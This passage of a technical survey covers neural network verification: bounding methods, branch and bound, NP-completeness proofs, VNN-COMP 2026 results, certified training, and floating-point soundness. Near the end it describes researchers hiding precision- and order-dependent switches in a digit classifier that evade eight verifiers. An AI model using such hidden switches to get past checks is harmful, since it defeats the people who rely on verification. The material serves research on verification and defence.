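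The bounds z and 1 − z rely on x lying between −1 and 1. If the only known range for x were −10 to 10, the same derivation would give p ≤ (x + 10)/2 and q ≤ (10 − x)/2, and p + q could be as large as 10. In a deep network, the input to a ReLU is the result of many earlier steps, so its range isn't known in advance. The exact method therefore depends on a quick, rough method to supply good ranges first.

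### Sending an interval through the network

The simplest way to get ranges is to run the network on intervals instead of numbers. This is a form of abstract interpretation, in which a program runs on simple descriptions of sets so that the result covers every possible output. The method takes little more computation than running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends. For the small network, it gives the range from 0 to 2 that earlier could not settle the specification.

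The loss happens in the final addition. p reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and q reaches its maximum of 1 at x = −1, but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if one x could produce both. In a network with many layers, every addition can introduce the same error, and each layer passes its widened intervals to the next.

### Straight lines above and below

A better description keeps track of x. Over [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU(x) runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) lies above the graph or touches it everywhere, so:

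ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the bounds from the relaxed switch, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 1 for every x in the interval, which proves the specification. For any ReLU whose input v ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line is u(v − l)/(u − l). If the range does not include values on both sides of zero, the ReLU is called stable. It is always active or always inactive over that range, so the verifier needs no approximation.

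Lower bounds leave more freedom. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the graph of ReLU, so ReLU(x) ≥ ax and ReLU(−x) ≥ −bx for any a and b between 0 and 1. Together they give

f(x) ≥ (a − b)x

and the lowest value of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is −|a − b|. If the slopes are equal, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum of f. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is only −1. Both bounds are correct, but the second would not prove that the output never falls below −0.5. The best slopes depend on how the rest of the network combines the ReLUs, so no fixed rule for choosing them is always good.

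A verifier can instead search for good slopes, much as training searches for good weights. Start with a = 1 and b = 0, where the bound is −1. Lowering a or raising b improves the bound. Changing each by 0.25 gives a = 0.75, b = 0.25 and a bound of −0.5, and a second such step gives a = b = 0.5 and a bound of 0. The verifier can stop at any point, though stopping early can make the bound less precise, because in exact arithmetic any slopes between 0 and 1 give a correct bound. In practice, verifiers also have to account for rounding.

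PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which describe several quantities in terms of shared unknowns, instead of searching for slopes. Over [−1, 1], a zonotope can represent ReLU(x) as x/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e and ReLU(−x) as −x/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e′, where e and e′ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The terms in x cancel in the sum, which leaves 0.5 + 0.25e + 0.25e′. This lies between 0 and 1, which is the exact range of f. In effect, the lower line has the same slope as the upper line, which happens to be the best choice here.

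### When straight lines are not enough

The small network is a little too easy for linear bounds. Consider another network with two ReLUs:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

For negative x the output is 0. It then rises with x until it reaches 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 from there on. The specification "for every x from −1 to 1, h(x) is below 0.6" is therefore true. To bound h from above, the verifier needs the upper line for ReLU(x) and, because of the minus sign, a lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5):

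h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5)

The best slope, a = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.75 for every x, so the linear bounds cannot prove the specification.

Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each one, and splitting a case again if its bound is inconclusive. Here, the verifier can split the interval at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0, both ReLUs are inactive and h(x) = 0. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x, and a lower bound of slope 1 on the other ReLU gives h(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The choice of split point matters, because splitting at −0.5 would have left a bound of about 0.67 on the right-hand piece and required another split.

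For the original network f, splitting the input at zero makes even plain interval bounds exact. On [0, 1], the first ReLU returns a value in [0, 1] and the second returns 0, so the sum lies in [0, 1], and the other half is symmetric. Intervals are less precise on h. For a piece of the line beyond 0.5, they give an upper bound of 0.5 plus the width of the piece, so every such piece must be narrower than 0.1. The verifier would need at least six pieces, where linear bounds needed two. If the specification were "h(x) is at most 0.5", which is also true, splitting with intervals would never finish, because every piece has some width. A designer of verifiers has to choose between bounds that are quick to compute but require many cases and bounds that take more computation but require fewer.

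Verifiers can split either the inputs or the ReLUs. Splitting an input's range works well for networks like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but a photograph has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes very little. To split a ReLU, the verifier treats its active and inactive states as separate cases. According to its developers in the competition report, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Splitting ReLUs always terminates, because once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each remaining case and linear programming gives an exact answer.

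The work therefore depends largely on how many ReLUs are unstable. If quick bounds show that 40 out of 50 ReLUs are stable, at most 1,024 cases remain instead of more than a thousand trillion. This number depends on how someone has written the function as well as on the function itself. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark takes an existing network and turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing any output. One can see how this is possible from the identity

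x = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

On the interval from 0 to 1, the left-hand side contains nothing to split, while the right-hand side has two unstable ReLUs.

### How α,β-CROWN combines the parts

α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, a method for computing linear bounds. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer and replaces each of them with a line. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative, as in the calculation for h. It then does the same for the layer before, until only the inputs remain. The largest value of a linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input can be set to one end of its range independently of the others.

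The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines. According to the developers' account, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the verifier uses gradient ascent to optimise the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together. Including the hidden layers helps because the range of a ReLU in a middle layer determines how far its upper line lies above its graph. If better slopes early in the network narrow that range, the lines in all later layers fit more closely.

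The β concerns splits. Suppose the verifier is working on the case in which ReLU(x) is active, so that it can replace the ReLU with x, and it needs a lower bound. If it minimises x over the whole interval from −1 to 1, it gets −1, although x cannot be negative in this case. The verifier can use that fact by subtracting βx, where β is a number that is not negative. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction cannot increase the value, and so

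x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x

Over [−1, 1], the right-hand side has a minimum of −|1 − β|, so setting β = 1 gives the correct bound, 0. Here β is a Lagrange multiplier. With a single input, shrinking the interval to [0, 1] would be simpler. In a deep network, however, the condition "this ReLU is active" depends on a complicated combination of thousands of inputs, and no box describes it. The multiplier includes this condition in the bound calculation, and the verifier can optimise β together with the slopes.

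The verifier also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but that exclude some false possibilities in the relaxed problem. In the running example, let z and z′ be the switches of the two ReLUs, with 1 meaning inactive. At least one can always be set to inactive, so z + z′ ≥ 1. Since p ≤ 1 − z and q ≤ 1 − z′, we get p + q ≤ 2 − (z + z′) ≤ 1. A cutting plane can express a fact about a pair of ReLUs, unlike a single ReLU's line. Such inequalities serve the same purpose as the rules that NeuralSAT learns from conflicts.

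All these calculations, like running a network, are mostly matrix multiplications, so they suit the graphics processors used to train networks. These processors can compute the bounds for many branches at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead use its optimised slopes to calculate tight ranges for the switches, then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. It also handles activation functions that don't consist of two linear pieces, such as tanh and sine, by bounding them with lines and splitting their ranges where necessary.

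The competition gives some idea of what splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen entered a minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs projected gradient descent and then tries CROWN and optimised slopes, but never splits. On the sentence classifiers of the safeNLP benchmark, SuperSimple found 662 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 161 specifications against α,β-CROWN's 418. On a set of networks that classify malware, the two tools proved 120 and 121 specifications. Finding counterexamples seems to need less machinery than proving that none exist, but the difference depends on the networks.

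### Why the worst case is hard

Better bounds and better splits have cut running times greatly, but there is good reason to doubt that any method will be fast on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question in NP is NP-complete if every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for all of them, including many that people have tried and failed for decades to solve quickly.

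To show that the ReLU problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate in the Reluplex paper. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in that argument. A counterexample consists of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and the Reluplex paper does not show that a short one always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive as the certificate. Given the list, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. Their argument also closes the gap, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution that is short enough to write down.

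The harder half of the proof translates an NP-complete question into a question about a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT. It asks whether one can make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable, where the formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Here is a formula with two clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

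Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − A. The first clause fails only if A, B and C are all 0, and ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The same recipe turns the second clause into ReLU(A + B − C − 1), which is 1 only if A = B = 1 and C = 0. The output

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) − ReLU(A + B − C − 1)

is therefore 1 if the formula is true and less than 1 if it is false.

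A network's inputs need not be 0 or 1, however. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, no clause counts as failed, and y₁ is 1 even for a formula that nobody can make true. The network needs a second output to rule out such half-truths. One way to build it is to add up, over all variables, the term

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

For x between 0 and 1, t(x) is 0 at both ends and positive in between. If y₂ is the sum t(A) + t(B) + t(C), then y₂ ≤ 0 forces every variable to be 0 or 1. The verifier then looks for inputs between 0 and 1 with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. It will find some, such as A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0, and these values make the formula true. For a formula that cannot be true, it would have to prove that no such inputs exist. The translation is quick, since it uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable. A verifier that settled every such problem in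 polynomial time would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange report that the original translation in the Reluplex paper did not fully exclude values between true and false, and they repair it. They also show that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easier. For example, a network with at most ten ReLUs requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs it has.

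### From worst cases to trained networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this kind of translation to produce problems with known answers. It contains 50 formulas that can be true and 50 that cannot, with between 2 and 100 variables, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 correctly within the time limit. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but none of the 50 proofs.

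This is consistent with NP-completeness, which limits only how slowly the solving time can grow on the hardest problems (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that no fast method for NP-complete problems exists). A particular problem may still be easy, and 100 variables is small for modern Boolean solvers. Trained networks could be easier to verify than these artificial ones because many of their ReLUs are stable on a small set of inputs, or harder because they are much larger.

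Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems, taken from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. It ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. For one network design, it ran out of time on 14% of the problems when the training and the specification used changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, but on only 1% when both used 8/255. In a fixed network, larger changes can make the proof harder because they make more ReLUs unstable. But these were two networks with different weights, and training evidently has a large effect on how difficult the proof is.

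Researchers have also looked for classes of networks that can always be verified quickly. In an earlier version of their paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange thought it unlikely that anyone would find such a class that was also useful in practice. Their guess is reasonable because their hardness proofs require so little structure, but it is unproven. The competition includes one candidate, two-level lattice networks, whose special layout allows faster algorithms. Engineers who can choose a small controller's design may find such a network more useful than a faster general verifier.

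### Writing out the whole function

A verifier examines a network only as far as one specification requires. In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) instead rewrite the entire network as a decision diagram, which they call a Typed Affine Decision Structure. Each inner node tests whether a linear expression in the inputs is at least zero, and each leaf gives the network's output as a constant times the input, plus another constant.

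They build the structure by symbolic execution, which runs the network on the symbol x instead of a number. For the small network, the first ReLU adds the question "is x ≥ 0?". If the answer is no, the second ReLU must be active, so no second question is needed and the leaf is −x. If the answer is yes, the second ReLU adds the question "is −x ≥ 0?". The leaf is 0 if the answer is yes, which happens only at x = 0, and x otherwise. Schlüter and colleagues work through almost the same example, the function |x − y| written as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). They also merge equal parts of the diagram and remove questions already settled by earlier answers.

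Such a diagram is useful for more than proving a property or finding a counterexample. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, a continuous version of the logical operation "exclusive or" on two inputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting one network's diagram from the other's showed exactly where the networks disagree and by how much. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the input square, far from the corners where the task fixes the right answer. When the researchers turned the outputs into yes-or-no decisions, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed along the borders between the two classes. A verifier that returned a single counterexample would have shown only one point of disagreement.

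The diagram can be exponentially larger than the network, because it needs a separate path for every region in which the network is linear. Comparing two diagrams can take time proportional to the product of their numbers of regions, although in this experiment the diagram of their difference was only about twice as large as either original. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers based on constraint solving scale better, and write that even recognising handwritten digits requires special measures to keep the diagrams manageable. The method looks most useful for small networks about which people have many questions, such as a controller that they retrain regularly and want to compare with its previous version.

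## How large and how varied are the networks that can be checked today?

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it. Two other networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 properties posed for them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The property, the kinds of layers and the training method often matter more.

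### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers from eleven teams took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A secondary track added 245 problems. The participants voted on the main track's benchmarks and had proposed many of them, so the results partly reflect what developers of verifiers consider worth solving. Every tool ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics processor, and most time limits were a few minutes or less, so more hardware and longer time limits could allow more problems to be settled.

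The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark (10 for a right answer, −150 for a wrong one, 0 for "unknown") so that the best tool received 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible score. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the main track:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
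| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
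| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. Of the 209 that it did not settle, 200 ask whether an image classifier is robust. It settled every problem about aircraft collision avoidance, drone stability, the remaining life of aircraft parts, and networks inside databases and video streaming. The designers of several image benchmarks had removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the share of all images that α,β-CROWN can handle is higher than these figures suggest.

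More than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled had counterexamples. One new benchmark in the secondary track tests whether the aircraft networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of them. Evidently, many of the networks that verifiers can check do not meet the specifications people write for them.

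### Wrong answers and doubtful proofs

The last column of the table counts both false claims of proof and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says most of its 955 are missing or failed counterexamples, which he attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh the points from many correct ones. On the safeNLP sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, and its total of −3,270 counted as zero. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on the 94 main-track problems it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

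However, a false proof is not penalized unless someone refutes it. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had tried to remove every property for which an intensive search could find a counterexample, so another tool was unlikely to contradict ACT. All 200 proofs may be correct. But ACT gave seven wrong answers on a benchmark about distorted digits and three on the aircraft networks, so α,β-CROWN's 123 seems the safer figure for how many properties verifiers had proved.

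*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from a year earlier. On 200 problems about CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, NNV claimed 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN claimed 100. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance in checking counterexamples, other tools' counterexamples refuted 19 of NNV's proofs. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its high number of claimed proofs. Another tool, SobolBox, reports "proved" after sampling inputs and searching for extreme outputs, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound.

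### What changed since 2025

The total scores cannot show progress, because they only compare each tool with that year's best. The share of problems solved on the same benchmark is more informative:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | PyRAT 2025 | PyRAT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 43.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.5% | 88.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
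| Vision transformers | 62.5% | 61.5% | 41.5% | 35.0% |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 84.7% | 91.7% | 55.6% | 69.4% |
| Power grid | 91.3% | 98.6% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Databases and streaming | 100% | 100% | 20.6% | 84.0% |

Small differences may be due to chance, because the organisers redraw some of the problems each year. The rise on CIFAR-100 is probably too large to be due to chance. PyRAT may also have improved because it ran with a graphics processor in 2026 but not in 2025. Neither tool improved on vision transformers.

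### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck, which came second, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program from their instructions. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They say it combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they call "maybe new".

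Vibecheck scored at least as well as every other tool on 15 of the 24 main benchmarks. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, and it beat α,β-CROWN on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples, where α,β-CROWN made its only error. It did noticeably worse than α,β-CROWN on traffic signs and vision transformers. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, which people developed over several years, came eleventh, but it does not use a graphics processor.

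Verifiers may be unusually well suited to this way of programming because the methods are published, earlier competitions supply thousands of test problems, and counterexamples are easy to check. Vibecheck's clean record is good evidence that it doesn't make gross errors, but false proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, and as with ACT, one may have gone unnoticed. Bak also helps organise the competition, though the scoring is automatic and the results are public.

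### A large network with few free inputs

The network with 138 million parameters is VGG-16, an image classifier whose input contains 150,528 numbers. Some properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image. When only one pixel can change, almost all the values inside the network stay nearly constant, so most of its parameters hardly affect the difficulty of verification.

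A large network with few free inputs can take less work to verify than a small network with many. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of about the same size w, and each free input can vary by up to ε in either direction. The sum can then vary over a range of width 2εw if one input is free, and 2nεw if all of them are. A wide range is much more likely to extend to both sides of zero, which makes the ReLU unstable and adds to the work of verification.

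The competition's other large networks of this kind include image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the distance to another vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems about these generators.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. The drone stability benchmark has a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, but on the drone benchmark it found eight counterexamples and no proofs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 drone problems and proved 68 of the properties. The VGG-16 problems had an average time limit of 20 minutes each, whereas a vision transformer had a limit of 100 seconds.

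### Networks trained to be verified

Cordeiro and colleagues describe training a network for a property and verifying that property as two parallel pipelines. Certified training combines the two by training the network to be easier to verify. A common method sends an interval of inputs through the network at each training step and penalises the worst output that the resulting bounds allow. Training then favours weights that keep the bounds narrow.

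Training a network to satisfy an interval bound can make it less accurate. For the small network f, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Suppose training can only multiply the whole network by a constant c and must bring the interval bound below 1.5. The bound becomes 2c, so c must be below 0.75. A simple verifier can then prove the specification, but at x = 1 the network returns less than 0.75 instead of the correct value, 1. The original network already met the specification, so training made it less accurate only because the bound was imprecise.

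MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, reduces this problem by combining a penalty based on the worst input that a search can find, which may be too optimistic, with one based on the interval bounds, which are often too pessimistic. Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time in 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. The competition's "challenging certified training" benchmark comes from these networks, and the table below gives their results on 10,000 test images each. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label stays the same under every permitted change.

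| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

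Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Making the network robust to changes of 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and its answer is guaranteed on only about a third of the images. Few people would accept that performance in a product. The tradeoff is less severe at 2/255, but a change of two brightness steps out of 255 is barely visible.

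The timeouts make it impossible to tell from these results which network is more robust. At 2/255, the normal network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if every image that timed out were robust, the normal network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on robust training, and this comparison supports that claim.

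He chose 60 of these problems for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. With about six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Controllers in a physical loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so proving that one output is acceptable does not show that the system stays safe over time. One solution is a safety certificate, a function that marks a set of states as safe. A verifier must prove that the set contains no forbidden state and that the controller never takes the system out of it. If both hold, the system stays safe for as long as it runs, provided the model of the physics is right.

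The competition's Cersyve benchmark does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines the controller, the physics and the certificate, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The specification covers every state within fixed bounds, whereas a robustness specification covers only the inputs near one example. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

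VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer published in 2024, takes the safe actions from control theory instead. Engineers first prove that a range of actions is safe in each state, using a logic for systems with both discrete decisions and continuous motion. They then prove that the network always chooses actions within that range. Teuber and colleagues show that these two proofs together establish that the whole system is safe for unlimited time. Daggitt and colleagues followed the same plan, with simpler physics, when they used Agda and Marabou to verify a car in a crosswind.

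Realistic physics usually leads to nonlinear conditions. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The network may let the car continue only if at least that much distance remains, but a verifier limited to linear inequalities cannot check this condition because it contains v². Mosaic, the second part of the method, replaces such conditions with linear approximations and passes them to an ordinary verifier. When the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the exact condition. Teuber and colleagues applied both parts to networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they mapped the regions where the networks fail.

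The competition has since added nonlinear specifications, in a 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control that uses VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer, because their rules allow for counterexamples that fail only by a tiny numerical margin.

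### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than networks made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, because they multiply values that both depend on the input. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x · x a range from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative. Transformers also use softmax, which turns scores into proportions with exponentials and a division.

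The two vision transformers in the competition are very small. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads each, and together they have fewer than 150,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which built them, replaced a normalisation step that depends on the current input with one that is fixed after training, to make verification easier. The networks label 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be verified is robustness to a change of up to 1/255 in each colour value. A verifier that can settle no more than about six in ten of these problems within 100 seconds is a long way from being able to verify a modern language model.

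Proofs about text have so far concerned small models or narrow properties:

- The safeNLP proofs cover only the small classifier that comes after Sentence-BERT, which has about 4,000 parameters.
- In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. They proved for some texts that replacing words with listed synonyms could not change the classification.
- In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. These proofs cover the whole task, but the task is trivial.

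*ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper from the developers of NeuralSAT, is subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". The word "towards" seems accurate, because none of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a network that writes text, and there appears to be no published proof that a full-scale chatbot meets a broad safety requirement. Faster verification alone would not produce one, since nobody has written such a requirement as inequalities.

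### Who checks the verifier?

ACT checks the bounds it computes by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with those bounds. If it had concluded that f(x) never exceeds 0.8 for x from −1 to 1, the sample x = 0.9 would expose the mistake if f(0.9) were above 0.8. This check can miss errors, and ACT still gave ten wrong answers in the main track.

A proof certificate offers more, because it allows the kind of separate, simple checker that Arkoudas and Bringsjord proposed. For the claim that f(x) stays below 1.5, write p and q for the outputs of the two ReLUs. A certificate would contain the split into two cases and a short calculation for each:

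if x ≥ 0, then p = x and q = 0, so 1.5 ≤ p + q = x ≤ 1

if x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and q = −x, so 1.5 ≤ p + q = −x ≤ 1

Both lines start from an assumed counterexample and end in the false statement 1.5 ≤ 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable constants and add them up to get a false statement like this one. The certificate lists these constants for every case. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, and it doesn't need any information about how the verifier chose its splits or bounds. Proofs can be long, however, because one with a million cases needs a million such calculations.

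Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in 2022. In tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, nearly every proof attempt also produced a certificate, and running time increased only a little. The 2026 competition did not require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. Certificates would have settled the question of ACT's 200 proofs. With them, it would also matter much less whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier.

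One can also do the proof inside a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. In 2023, Brucker and Stell defined feed-forward networks in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, wrote a tool to import trained networks, and demonstrated it on a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. Such a proof requires very little trust, but a digit display is a far smaller input than the photographs in the competition. Certificates seem more practical for larger networks, since the fast verifier can search for the proof and the proof assistant would only need to prove the checker correct.

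Either way, the proof is about the network as a mathematical function, and the program that runs the network may behave differently from that function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* addresses the program directly, with 912 verification problems written in C. They include single activation functions, common layers and complete networks. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG-16.

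## What difficulties come from continuous values?

One of the benchmark problems in C concerns SoftSign, an activation function that maps any number into the range between −1 and 1:

s(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the real numbers, a larger input to s always gives a larger output, but this is not always true in 32-bit arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in which s(15) is 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

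Rounding can affect almost any network. Smooth activation functions, labels, and specifications that are only just true each cause difficulties for a different group of networks.

### The computer runs a different function

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. From 2²⁴ upwards, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2 apart, so the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The order of operations therefore matters:

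(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. A weighted sum in a network can have thousands of terms, and the order in which the computer adds them depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. One network file can therefore produce many slightly different functions.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns every result the network can give in use. They built sums like the one above into a network that reads handwritten digits and used them as hidden switches. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% when given ten images at a time and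 0.11% when given one.

They then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight missed both the switch that depends on precision and the best-hidden of the three switches that depend on the order of addition. The best-hidden switch never fired in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so it is more a gap in the guarantee than a practical danger. The precision switch did fire, and anyone who verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then runs it in 32-bit arithmetic could encounter it.

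Interval bounds remain sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that if the order can vary, bounds computed for one order may not contain the result of another. Adding the largest numbers first does not fix this, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

These were sabotaged networks, however. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. He examined a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how fast a function can change. For the small network f, L is 1. If the top score leads another by a margin m, and L limits how fast that margin changes, then the lead survives every input change of size up to ε when

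m > L · ε

The certifier computes this test in exact arithmetic and has been formally verified, but it assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers he tried, although only for permitted changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found no ordinary 8-bit image that disproved a test image's certificate.

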